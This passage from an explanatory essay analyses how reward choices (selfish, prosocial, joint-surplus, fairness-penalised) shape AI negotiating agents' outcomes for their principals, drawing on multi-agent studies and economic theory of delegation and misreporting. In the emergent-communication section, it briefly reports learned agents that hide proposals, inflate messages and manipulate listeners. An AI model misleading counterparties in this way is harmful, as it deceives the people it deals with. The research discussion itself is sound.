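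Random values from 0 to 10 average 5, and the higher of two such values averages about 6.8. An agent that always takes the whole pool therefore collects about 73 per cent of the best possible total, or 80 per cent if it leaves its partner the items it values at zero. Selfish pairs scored close to this both when they communicated only with symbols and when they could not communicate at all. Noukhovitch and colleagues reran the selfish game in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) and found that without communication one agent did take nearly everything. A score of 0.77 can therefore look respectable even when one of the two principals got almost nothing.

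The same arithmetic suggests that the prosocial pairs were doing something better. If one agent keeps the items it values above 5 and leaves the rest, the pair collects about 93 per cent of the best total without exchanging any information, and the agent that chooses gets about 57 per cent of the points. A rule like this probably explains most of the 0.95. Under it, the other principal does reasonably well on average, although the agent that chooses doesn't consider that principal's preferences.

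The larger problem is that the highest total sometimes requires giving one side everything. This happens when that side values every type of item more than the other does, which is the case in about three games out of ten, given how the program draws pools and values. A pair of agents that scores 0.99 must therefore leave one principal with little or nothing in many games, and agents will do so more reliably as they get better at maximizing the total.

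One of the printed games between prosocial agents shows the effect. The first agent initially plans to keep five cherries and the only strawberry, worth 44 points to its principal. After hearing from its partner, it gives up the strawberry, which is worth 9 points to its own principal and 10 to the other. This raises the total from 72 to 73 but lowers its principal's score from 44 to 35. The final split of 35 to 38 is fair, but the reward would have favored the same concession even if it had left the first agent's principal with nothing.

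Rewarding both agents for the total has a reasonable defence. Someone who plays many games, with new values each time, will sometimes give way and sometimes benefit. When the total is maximised, each side averages about 3.4 points per item in the pool, compared with 2.5 if they split every type equally. But a principal who negotiates once, or who reports smaller numbers than other people, can't count on being compensated later.

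### Selfish agents paired with prosocial ones

When two prosocial agents are paired, each one's reward includes the other's gains. Cao and colleagues also trained one agent against a community of ten, of which either one or five were prosocial and the rest selfish. For each round of training, the program picked a member at random, and both agents learned from the games they played. In some versions, the agent could see a tag that identified its opponent.

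The researchers tested the agent only against the prosocial members. They report a selfish agent's score as a share of what the whole pool was worth to it, so a score of 1.0 means that it got every item it valued. When it moved first and the agents saw only proposals, it scored 0.81 or 0.82 without name tags. With name tags, it scored 0.96 if the community had one prosocial member and 1.0 if it had five. With symbols only, it scored between 0.97 and 1.0 whether or not it could see names. Cao and colleagues do not give the prosocial partner's score, but when the selfish agent scored 1.0, the partner could have received only items that the selfish agent considered worthless.

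An agent rewarded for the total is easy to exploit in this way because it has no good reason to refuse a lopsided deal. If the other side insists on everything, accepting produces a fairly high total and refusing produces zero. Name tags help the selfish agent because it can demand everything from opponents that give in and still compromise with those that don't. The agents also inferred their opponents' reward schemes from conduct alone, and their internal representations of the names fell into clusters that matched those schemes.

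For prosocial trained agents, Cao and colleagues report the pair's total, which ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. Name tags raised it in some settings and lowered it in others. The total was highest in a community with five prosocial members and no name tags, the only setting where the symbols came to carry information. The researchers suspect that agents that could see names used them to identify cooperative partners and ignored the messages.

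*Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) reports the scores of both sides. Its agents negotiate over which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause is good or bad for each side, and each side can score at most 1. Unlike Cao's, the prosocial reward here gives the agent its own points if the deal is Pareto-efficient and both sides score above zero, and a penalty otherwise. It therefore protects the counterparty from a loss without giving the counterparty's points equal weight.

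| First agent | Second agent | Average scores | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 0.65 and 0.66 | 96% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 0.54 and 0.69 | 88% |
| Selfish | Prosocial | 0.73 and 0.55 | 92% |
| Selfish | Selfish, trained separately | 0.42 and 0.48 | 59% |

The selfish agent did best against a prosocial one, and most of its gain was a loss to the prosocial agent's principal. Two selfish agents that had trained together usually reached a deal because one of them had learned to give way. When the researchers paired selfish agents that had trained with different partners, four games in ten ended without a deal, and both sides did worse than any pair in the first three rows. A principal who expects to meet prosocial agents has an incentive to use a selfish one, even though all principals do worse if they all do this.

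Sunder and colleagues also trained an agent on the sum of both sides' scores. On each turn, it chose which of the four existing agents to follow. Against the two selfish agents it scored 0.54 and 0.55, while they scored 0.66 and 0.71. It outscored both prosocial agents, but one of them only narrowly, by 0.64 to 0.61. So the principal's result under a joint-surplus reward depended heavily on how someone else had trained the other agent.

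In games with 38 people, the selfish agents did little better for their own side than the prosocial agents, averaging 0.58 and 0.61 compared with 0.58 and 0.57. The people did much worse against the selfish agents, averaging 0.44 and 0.39, than against the prosocial ones, where they averaged 0.62 and 0.57. This resembles the 2017 results, in which the agent that bargained hardest left its partners much worse off and gained nothing overall. The players were the researchers' colleagues and earned a reward for each game in which they outscored the agent, which may have made them readier to block a deal than someone with a real contract to sign.

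A prosocial reward does not always hurt the principal. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies a game in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or gather mushrooms. Hunting together earns each player 2, gathering earns 1 whatever the other does, and hunting alone brings a loss. If hunting alone loses 2, a selfish player should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to hunt too. For a player that weighs both payoffs equally, the threshold drops to 37.5 per cent. This player is more willing to risk hunting first, its partner learns that hunting is safe, and both end up with 2.

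Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making just one player prosocial can raise that player's long-run payoff in such games. The proof assumes that both players prefer the same outcome and that the only obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. Negotiators share such an interest in avoiding a breakdown and in trading items they value differently. But when they divide something both want, such as the hats in the first section's example, a concession by one side benefits only the other.

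### Whether selfish agents can learn to communicate

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, but suggested that selfish agents might learn to communicate if they met repeatedly and could punish a lie. Later work found that the conclusion was too broad even for agents that meet only once.

When Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the selfish game, they found that the random turn limit had not removed the first-mover advantage, and they could not reproduce the original result for symbols alone. One agent dominated and learned to hide its proposals, which makes sense because an agent that already gets nearly everything has little to gain from a better-informed partner. When the researchers changed the rule for ending the game, selfish agents learned to communicate. The original failure therefore seems to have come at least partly from the rules about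 turns, and a trainer who blamed only the selfish reward would have mistakenly changed the reward instead of those rules.

The researchers also built a simpler game in which they could vary how far the interests of speaker and listener diverged. Agents communicated even when their interests only partly overlapped, and they communicated more when the overlap was greater. The researchers distinguish communication from manipulation, because a message that changes what a listener does may benefit only the speaker.

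In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) put a learning program in the adviser's role in Crawford and Sobel's model. They prove that when the adviser and listener have no conflict of interest, any stable result of the learning must be highly informative, capturing at least 98 per cent of the possible benefit in their main example. Communication is still imperfect because the program has to keep trying random messages to learn. The listener therefore treats all its messages with some caution, and the program begins to exaggerate to compensate.

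When its interests conflict with the listener's, the program never settles on a fixed way of speaking. In simulations it uses one message for all the high values of x. For lower values it keeps inflating its reports and the listener keeps adjusting, so the meanings of the messages cycle. At any moment the messages are still very informative, and both sides do better than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel found. This result assumes that the listener always knows how the program currently uses its messages and can correct for any inflation. Someone who meets a trained negotiating agent for the first time doesn't know this and may believe an inflated claim.

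## Rewards that mix own gain, joint gain and fairness

Designers have also tried rewards that lie between the principal's own payoff and joint surplus. Some mix the principal's gain with the other side's, and others subtract a penalty for unequal results.

### A penalty for inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a formula for inequity aversion in 1999, because the assumption that everyone is selfish didn't fit how people actually bargain. Chawla and colleagues used it as a training reward in the item-division game. If x is the agent's own score and y its partner's, the reward is

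x − a × max(0, y − x) − b × max(0, x − y).

The agent loses *a* points of reward for every point it ends up behind its partner and *b* points for every point it ends up ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume *b* is no larger than *a*, so being ahead is never penalized more than being behind by the same amount. They also keep *b* below 1, because otherwise an agent that is ahead would lose no reward by throwing away its own points.

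Setting both numbers to 0 gives the own-payoff reward. The table shows this setting and two others applied to A's agent in the example from the first section.

| Deal (A, B) | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0.75, b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9) | 4 | −1 | 0.25 |
| (7, 6) | 7 | 7 | 6.25 |
| (10, 3) | 10 | 10 | 4.75 |

The last column uses the setting that Chawla and colleagues call fair, and (7, 6) earns the highest reward there. The middle column penalises the agent only for being behind, so (10, 3) still earns the most. In that column, having no deal earns a reward of 0, which is more than the agent gets for accepting (4, 9), although that deal is worth 4 points to its principal. This happens whenever a is above 0.8.

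When the agent is ahead, its reward is (1 − b)x + by, a weighted sum of the two scores. As in the first section, its choice therefore changes abruptly, here at b = 0.5. When b is below 0.5, the agent prefers (10, 3), and in the price example a seller's agent asks for the highest price the buyer will accept. When b is above 0.5, the agent prefers (7, 6), and the seller's agent asks for 80.

When the agent is behind, the reward equals (1 + a)x − ay, so the partner's points reduce it. If A gets only the book and B gets everything else, the deal is (4, 9). If A also keeps the three balls, which are worthless to A, the deal becomes (4, 6), and under the fair setting A's reward rises from 0.25 to 2.5. B loses 3 points and A's principal gains nothing. The joint surplus and the Nash product are both higher for (4, 9). So a trainer who uses this penalty should check how often the agent closes wasteful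 deals, as well as how equal its deals are.

### A fair reward or a tougher practice partner

The 2017 agents had practised against an imitation agent that accepted almost anything, and they then drove people away. Chawla and colleagues compared two ways to fix this. One rewarded the agent for fairness. The other kept the own-payoff reward but replaced the practice partner with one that would refuse bad offers.

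They first trained one selfish and one fair agent against the imitation agent, then used these two as fixed practice partners for four more agents, two with each reward. Every agent practised in about 16,000 conversations, and any conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and scored 0 for both sides. Each of the six agents then bargained with about 100 people recruited online, who could win a bonus that depended partly on their performance.

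| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Total | No deal | Total in agreed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation agent | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% | 12.35 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% | 12.67 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% | 12.01 |
| Selfish | Imitation agent | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% | 12.82 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% | 12.96 |
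| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% | 13.39 |

The fair reward worked with every practice partner. It cut failed negotiations to about one in twenty, and people earned more against the fair agents, averaging 5.73 points compared with 5.16 against the selfish ones. In agreed deals, the fair agents scored about half a point less for the principal than the selfish ones did, 6.28 compared with 6.79. But they closed more deals, and the researchers found no significant difference in the agents' own points over all negotiations.

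The practice partner mattered a great deal for the selfish reward. The selfish agent that had practised against another selfish agent failed half as often as the one that had practised against the imitation agent. Its reward didn't include the other side's outcome, but it learned to give way because, when its partner held out, the conversation ran to 20 messages and both got nothing. Practising against a fair partner didn't teach this. When Chawla and colleagues had the six agents play one another, the selfish agents trained against milder partners took advantage of the fair ones and mostly deadlocked with each other.

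This last agent also has the highest total in the table, and the researchers present it as the best of the six, citing Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the idea that people who pursue their own interest can end up serving everyone's. But the same selfish reward also produced the two lowest totals in the table, and the evidence that this agent created more value than the fair agents is weak. Its lead over the best of them is 0.18 points, much less than the standard error of either average, and the researchers report no direct test. The lead is larger in agreed deals, at 0.72 points, but chance could still explain it. Only one agent was trained for each row, so a lucky training run could also explain part of the lead. The agent's own score, the only thing it was rewarded for, was slightly below that of two of the three fair agents. The safer conclusion is that a tougher partner brought a selfish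 agent level with the fair ones.

Chawla and colleagues print a dialogue to show this agent's creativity. The pool holds one book, three hats and one ball. The person values only the book, at 10. The agent values the book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 5. It first asks for the ball and the book, then gives up the book and takes the ball and two hats, so the person scores 10 and the agent 7. This is a good deal for both, but the person ends up with a hat that only the agent values. A better negotiator would have taken that hat too, getting 8 for its principal without lowering the person's score.

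People liked the fair agents more and were more satisfied with the outcome, though the selfish agent trained with the tougher partner came close. Chawla and colleagues point out that such impressions matter more when the same parties will meet again, which was not the case in their study.

With the own-payoff reward, the developer doesn't need to know the counterparty's values, but the second remedy still needs a practice partner that refuses offers realistically. Each agent also had a single fixed partner, so making that partner tougher didn't add variety. The researchers think an agent meant to do the best for itself should practise against many personalities. They tried to train such an agent, but found the training unstable.

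### Letting the user set the weight

Instead of fixing the balance in training, a developer can leave it to the user. Stern, Kraus and Sarne (2022), in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, describe an agent called HerbT+ that negotiates with two other parties at once. It aims to maximise

(1 − β) × own utility + β × the average utility of all three parties,

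where the user picks β between 0 and 1. Its own utility is also part of the average, so the weights are less even than they look. At β = 0.5 the principal's utility carries two-thirds of the weight and each of the others one-sixth.

HerbT+ is a hand-designed strategy that needs no earlier training but learns about its opponents during a negotiation. The parties take turns to accept the current offer, replace it or end the talks, and a deal needs everyone's consent. HerbT+ has access only to its own utilities. For each opponent, it uses the offers that opponent has made, accepted and rejected to fit a statistical model of how likely the opponent is to accept any given offer. It treats this probability as an estimate of the opponent's utility. In tests, the estimate's correlation with the opponent's actual utility was above 0.5, so it is useful but rough.

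Stern and colleagues tried to compute the expected value of proposing each offer, but this did worse than giving every offer two separate scores and adding them up:

- The own-gain score uses a minimum that starts at 1, the principal's best possible outcome, and falls steadily towards the value of no deal. An offer worth less than the minimum to the principal scores 0. An offer worth more scores the average probability that the opponents accept it.
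- The joint-gain score adds the principal's utility to the square of each opponent's estimated utility, then divides by the number of parties. The squaring is there to limit the damage from poor estimates.

HerbT+ multiplies the first score by 1 − β and the second by β, and proposes the offer with the highest sum. It accepts another party's offer if it scores at least as well as HerbT+'s own next proposal, after allowing for the loss from delay.

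Suppose an offer is worth 0.6 to the principal, and the model estimates that the opponents will accept it with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. The joint-gain score is (0.6 + 0.64 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.50. Early on, when the minimum is 0.7, the own-gain score is 0, so at β = 0.5 the offer scores 0.25. Once the minimum falls below 0.6, the own-gain score becomes 0.65 and the offer scores 0.57. The user's weight therefore affects how soon the agent concedes as well as which deal it prefers.

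This design differs from a true joint surplus in two ways. It squares the opponents' estimated utilities, so 0.5 counts as only 0.25, while the principal's own utility counts in full. Also, an opponent that refuses everything except its own demands will appear to value nothing else, so an agent rewarded for joint gain will tend to give it what it demands.

An earlier version of HerbT+, equivalent to β = 1, won the social-welfare category of the repeated multilateral league at the 2018 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), according to Stern and colleagues. In ANAC, programs entered by researchers negotiate against each other. The competition began in 2010 and at first ranked programs only by their own utility. Since 2014 it has also scored them on social welfare, the average utility of everyone in the negotiations they took part in. Stern and colleagues tested HerbT+ against 63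 programs from the 2015 to 2018 competitions, and at β = 1 it achieved the highest social welfare in six of the seven scenarios.

It did so mainly by agreeing early. In most scenarios, a deal loses value with each round. HerbT+ rejected fewer than 1% of offers when a deal in the last round was worth only a fifth of the same deal at the start. To check whether the rest of its design mattered, Stern and colleagues entered a program that accepted every offer. Under this steep discounting, the program finished in the top three of 17 for social welfare in all four scenarios where they tried it. Its advantage shrank when deals lost value more slowly, and HerbT+ then did clearly better. Still, a trainer who used social welfare as the only reward where deals lose value quickly could end up with an agent that hardly negotiates.

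How much the principal loses from this depends on the situation. Stern and colleagues report the average value of the offers that HerbT+ accepted at β = 1, both to its own side and to all three parties. The average for the other two parties can be found by subtraction.

| Scenario | Best possible average utility | Steep discounting: own side | Steep discounting: other two | No discounting: own side | No discounting: other two |
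|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

In scenario B, where the parties' preferences conflict most, the other two parties got more than twice as much as the principal when time was short. In scenario D, where preferences are mostly compatible, the principal did better than the other two when time was not short. Rewarding an agent for joint gain hurts its principal when the parties want the same things and someone has to concede quickly.

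The table doesn't give the principal's loss from raising β, because it lacks the same figures at β = 0. For negotiations against the mixed field, Stern and colleagues plot only the combined score at each weight. The definition of that score changes with β, so it can't separate the principal's loss from everyone else's gain. They do report own utility directly for negotiations in which all three parties use HerbT+ with the same β. There, the average party's own utility rises in all seven scenarios as everyone puts more weight on joint gain, for example from 0.56 to 0.73 in scenario A and from 0.36 to 0.51 in scenario B. By contrast, eight of the 15 leading competition programs never reached a deal with copies of themselves in scenario A.

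### When two fair agents disagree

Three copies of HerbT+ share a rule, but agents from different developers may not. Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents' rules differ, using repeated play of the first section's game, with its two agreements worth (4, 1) and (2, 2). They trained agents in pairs, then matched agents from different pairs.

Each agent played its part in the outcome that was best by its assigned rule. If it detected that the other agent was cheating, it switched to trying to lower that agent's reward. The rule was either the sum of the two payoffs or that sum minus a penalty for inequality. The second rule resembles the Fehr-Schmidt reward but scores the outcome for the pair instead of for one side. In this game the best outcome is (4, 1) by the first rule and (2, 2) by the second, so agents with different rules each keep playing their part in a different agreement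 and get nothing, with no way to respond to the mismatch.

In a second game, disagreement can turn into punishment. Two players collect coins on a grid. They can pick up one kind only by stepping on it together, which produces the highest total but benefits one player more. The other kind belongs to a single player, who can take it alone. The sum rule requires both players to always go for the shared coins, but under the inequality rule, the player who gains less from them may sometimes take a coin of its own. An agent following the sum rule treats this as cheating and punishes the other player.

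In the table, 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two rules, and 0 means a complete breakdown. "Either" describes an adaptable agent that can follow both rules.

| One player's rule | Other player: sum | Other player: inequality penalty | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

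Cooperation fell to 0.12 in one of the two mixed pairings but was high, at 0.92, in the other, probably because the players' positions in the game differ. If the worse-off player follows the sum rule, it never takes the extra coins that its partner would have allowed, so there is nothing to punish.

Agents can fail to cooperate even without different fairness rules. Stastny and colleagues also used a training method with no stated fairness rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs cooperated with each other. In the game with two agreements, separate runs settled on different ones, and their agents failed to cooperate when matched.

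Fair agents should reach agreement easily when all the usual fairness rules recommend the same split, and some evidence from language models fits this. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, divide 10 dollars. One model proposed a split and the other accepted or refused, for up to five rounds. The researchers instructed each model to be greedy, fair or selfless, but did not train it on any reward. Two fair models reached a deal every time, almost always in the first round. Because money was on a common scale and the models had equal positions, "fair" could only mean 5 dollars each. Two greedy models also agreed 94 per cent of the time, and the greedy and selfless models divided the money more evenly than the researchers expected from those instructions. Yadav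 and colleagues suspect that earlier training on human preferences made the models less extreme. An instruction to be greedy or fair may therefore be a weaker test than a reward.

For the harder case, Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can change rules. Each agent starts with one rule from a list it considers acceptable. If the other agent's moves fit a different rule on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only moves that fit none of the rules. The pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.91 when only the sum agent could change rules, and 0.69 when only the other agent could. In the simpler game, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

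The experiment made this easier than it would be in practice, because the agents knew each other's payoffs. A negotiator who doesn't know them can't easily tell whether the other side's demand comes from principle or self-interest. In the game with two agreements, a selfish second player would also demand equality, and a selfish first player would also demand the agreement with the larger sum.

Adaptability can also leave a principal worse off. An agent that accepts both rules will end up following the inequality rule when it faces an agent that accepts only that rule. If the first player is the adaptable one, its principal gets 2 instead of 4. If the second player is adaptable and the first insists on the sum rule, the second player's principal gets 1 instead of 2. Stastny and colleagues argue that no design avoids this problem. Suppose each rule is stable, meaning that neither player could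 gain by abandoning it alone. Then two agents that insist on different rules can each get at most what the other's rule would have given them, which here is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. An agent that does better than this against stubborn opponents must give up that stability, which leaves it open to exploitation. Each principal therefore prefers its own agent to be stubborn, as long as the other side's agent is not.

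## When principals choose the reward or report the utilities

In the experiments described so far, the researchers set both agents' rewards. In a market, each principal picks its own agent and cares only about its own result. Principals can also misstate their values, whatever reward their agents follow. Economists studied both problems decades ago with managers, lawyers and salespeople in mind. Their results help explain why a joint-surplus objective can work when one designer imposes it and fail when each side can abandon it.

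### Choosing an agent

Suppose that before the negotiation in the item example, each principal chooses either an own-payoff agent or a joint-surplus agent. Two joint-surplus agents have no preference among (4, 9), (7, 6) and (10, 3), so assume they pick each equally often and average (7, 6). An own-payoff agent that meets a joint-surplus agent gets its favourite of the three, which is (10, 3) if it acts for A and (4, 9) if it acts for B. With probability p, two own-payoff agents fail to agree and both sides score 0. Otherwise they settle on (7, 6).

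| | B's agent: joint surplus | B's agent: own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent: joint surplus | (7, 6) | (4, 9) |
| A's agent: own payoff | (10, 3) | (7 − 7p, 6 − 6p) |

If B has a joint-surplus agent, A gets 10 with an own-payoff agent and 7 with a joint-surplus agent. If B has an own-payoff agent, A gets 7 − 7p with an own-payoff agent and 4 with a joint-surplus agent, so A does better with an own-payoff agent when p is below 3/7. The corresponding comparisons for B are 9 against 6, and 6 − 6p against 3, so B's threshold is 1/2. When p is below 3/7, both principals therefore do better with an own-payoff agent, whatever the other chooses. This makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma, because both do worse with two own-payoff agents than with two joint-surplus agents. With p at 0.2, for example, they average 5.6 and 4.8 instead of 7 and 6.

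When p is between 3/7 and 1/2, A prefers to yield to a tough opponent but B does not, because yielding leaves A with 4 and B with only 3. The only stable result is (4, 9). When p is above 1/2, each principal prefers to yield if the other is certain to be tough, so (10, 3) and (4, 9) are both stable and each principal wants the other to yield. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. In that equilibrium, with p at 0.6, both pick own-payoff agents most of the time, and A averages about 4.9 and B about 3.5.

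These assumptions are illustrative. The most doubtful is probably that a joint-surplus agent holds out for a total of 13, because the prosocial agents of Cao and colleagues sometimes let a selfish opponent take everything it valued. If A's agent did the same, A would get 0 instead of 4, and an own-payoff agent would be better for A at any p below 1. Failure rates near the thresholds have occurred, for example among the separately trained selfish agents of Sunder and colleagues, although the stakes were different.

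Toughness can also be a matter of degree. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always increases the risk of a breakdown. That risk limits how tough either player will be, and the only equilibrium is an equal split, except that a player who is more averse to risk gets a smaller share. So letting principals choose tough agents need not produce a lopsided deal, but some negotiations will fail.

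### An agent as a commitment

Above p = 1/2, a principal gains from an own-payoff agent only if the other principal believes it will not back down. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed in the 1950s that hiring someone can create this belief. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions to follow a strategy as a device that commits its principal to that strategy. For example, a seller who would accept 65 if pressed can do better by sending someone who has no authority to go below 90.

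John Vickers applied this reasoning to competing firms in 1985. Two years later, Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked what a firm's owners should reward its manager for when the rival's manager will know the answer. The owners care only about profit. They can tell the manager to maximise

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue,

where α is a number the owners choose. Profit is revenue minus cost, so this equals revenue minus α times cost. A manager with α below 1 therefore behaves as if production were cheaper than it is, and produces more.

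Suppose two firms can each make a unit for 40, and the market price is 100 minus their combined output. Fershtman and Judd's formulas then give these results:

| Firm 1's α | Firm 2's α | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 and 225 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 and 288 |

In the second row, firm 1's owners raise their profit by telling their manager not to maximise it. Firm 2's manager knows that firm 1 will produce a lot and cuts output to keep the price from falling further. But firm 2's owners can do the same, and when both firms do it, they end up in the third row, where both earn less than if neither had. If the other firm keeps α at 0.7, a firm that goes back to rewarding its manager for profit alone earns only 256, so neither firm's owners can do better by switching back alone.

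The direction of the distortion depends on how the rival reacts. If the firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, a high price from one encourages the other to raise its own. Fershtman and Judd find that owners then pay managers to keep sales low, so the best delegate is a soft one. In the choice game, as in the first case, toughness on one side makes the other retreat, but this may not hold in every negotiation. Where a generous opening offer draws a generous reply, a principal might gain from an agent that visibly gives weight to the other side's interests.

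Fershtman and Judd did not let owners reward a manager for the rival's profits, which is what a joint-surplus reward would do. One reason was that such a contract could be illegal, since it would help the firms collude. They also thought allowing it would not change their main result, because each firm wants the other's manager, but not its own, to cooperate.

### Instructions the other side cannot see

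Firm 2's manager cut output because it knew firm 1's contract. If the contract is secret, changing it doesn't affect what the other side does, so the owners do best with a contract that makes the manager act exactly as they would have. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved a version of this. Secret contracts cannot serve as commitments when principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that a contract exists that solves the ordinary problems of hiring an agent. The possible equilibrium outcomes are then the same as without agents.

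Katz added that these conditions usually fail. A contract that exists for another purpose, such as sharing risk with the agent, may still commit the agent in its dealings with others.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002) give a further exception in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, using a small bargaining game. Player 1 can make a low offer, which gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Acting alone, player 2 will accept the low offer, since $1 is better than nothing, and player 1 knows this.

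Now player 2 can hire a delegate on a tough contract, which pays the delegate only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. If player 1 can read the contract, player 1 makes the high offer and keeps $1, because the delegate would refuse a low offer and leave player 1 with nothing. Player 2 gets $5 less the cost of the delegate. If player 1 can see only that there is a delegate, player 1 must allow for a weak contract, which pays the delegate for accepting any offer. A low offer then earns player 1 $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, so player 1 makes the high offer whenever the chance of a tough contract is above four in five.

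This game has equilibria in which player 2 hires nobody and equilibria in which player 2 hires a delegate and gets the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the equilibria with a delegate are more reasonable. Player 2 would not pay a delegate to do what player 2 would have done alone, so player 1 should infer from the delegate's presence that the contract is tough.

That inference is weaker for software. In Koçkesen and Ok's model, hiring a delegate is costly and has no purpose except to change the outcome. An AI negotiator may cost very little, and a principal might use one simply to save time, so its presence reveals little about its reward. The other side would need some evidence of the reward itself, or a record of past conduct. Fershtman and Judd expected managers to learn each other's true incentives through repeated play, and the agents of Cao and colleagues similarly inferred an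 opponent's reward scheme from its behaviour. A principal with a tough agent wants the other side to learn the agent's reward, while a principal with a joint-surplus agent has reason to hide it from an own-payoff opponent.

### Misstating what a deal is worth

Even if a platform requires joint-surplus agents on both sides, the agents have to learn their principals' values from the principals. If a principal reports a false value, an honest agent will unknowingly pass it on.

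Under a joint-surplus objective, the lie is simple because the sum depends on the scale of the reported values. If A reports each hat at 4 instead of 3, the reported total is highest when A gets both hats. Requiring each party's values to add up to 10, as Lewis and colleagues did, does not prevent this. A can report the book at 2 and each hat at 4, and the reported total is still highest when A gets all three items.

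Rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change the outcome under Nash's rule, but a party can still gain by misreporting the shape of its preferences. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a good. B's satisfaction rises in proportion to its share, while A's rises with the square root of its share, so each further unit means less to A than the last. A's utility function is concave, which also describes someone averse to risk. The Nash product is highest when A gets about 33 units. If A claims that its satisfaction is also proportional to its share, it gets 50.

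Crawford and Varian (1979) analysed this kind of misreporting in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. According to the summary in Kıbrıs (2002), *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, each party's best report under Nash's rule is the least concave one that still ranks outcomes correctly, whatever the other party reports. With a single good, both parties report satisfaction proportional to their share, and the good is divided equally. Lying therefore wastes nothing here and only removes the penalty for being cautious. The result depends on limiting what the parties can claim. If A could report satisfaction that rises with the square of its share, it would get 67 against an honest B.

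With several goods, a party can also lie about which ones it prefers. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, compared the result of such lies with a market in which both parties have equal budgets and prices adjust until everything sells. He showed that any allocation this market could produce from the parties' true values is also an equilibrium outcome when they can misreport those values, for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

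If a lottery can divide a hat, the market prices in the item example are 4 for the book, 3 for a hat and 1 for a ball. The pool costs 13, so each party has 6.5 to spend. A buys the book and five-sixths of a hat, B buys everything else, and both score 6.5. In the corresponding equilibrium, both parties report these prices as their own values, so A claims that a ball is worth 1, though A has no use for balls, and B claims that the book is worth 4.

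Neither party can do better by changing its report, even to the truth. Nash's rule gives each party at least half of what it claims the whole pool is worth. B claims 13, so B always receives items worth at least 6.5 by its own report, and A can never get items worth more than 6.5 by B's report. The book and five-sixths of a hat are the best A can do within that limit. But because the two reports are identical, many divisions tie, and the outcome depends on how the parties break the tie, which Sobel's game also lets them choose.

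This outcome is surprisingly good given that both parties lie, since it matches what honest reports would have produced under Nash's rule. But it is only one equilibrium, and Kıbrıs points out that manipulated outcomes can even be Pareto-inefficient. He also shows that when two parties exchange goods and both report a fixed value per unit, every equilibrium is a market outcome of this kind. A platform could therefore restrict reports to that form, but this helps only if the parties reach an equilibrium, which two strangers negotiating once may not.

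Lies about outside options can destroy the whole surplus. If A falsely claims an outside option worth 5 and B is honest, Nash's rule selects (10, 3) instead of (7, 6), as it would if the claim were true. If B makes the same claim and A is honest, the rule selects (4, 9). If both claim 5, it selects (7, 6) again. But if A claims 8 and B claims 5, no deal appears acceptable to both, so they make no deal and lose the 13 points they could have shared.

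### Why honest trade needs a subsidy

A negotiator who doesn't know the other side's true values can't tell how far it is safe to exaggerate. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure completely solves this problem. They considered one seller and one buyer, each of whom knows only their own value for an object, and four properties that a procedure might have:

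- Each side does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does.
- Taking part is voluntary. Someone who knows their own value, but not the other side's, never expects to lose by joining.
- The procedure needs no money from outside.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller.

No procedure has all four if the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap. Dropping the honesty requirement to allow bluffing, as real bargaining does, would not help. Given any procedure and the strategies people use in equilibrium, one could build a second procedure that asks for their values and carries out those strategies for them. Nobody would have a reason to lie to it, and it would produce the same deals, so whatever is impossible for honest procedures is impossible for all procedures.

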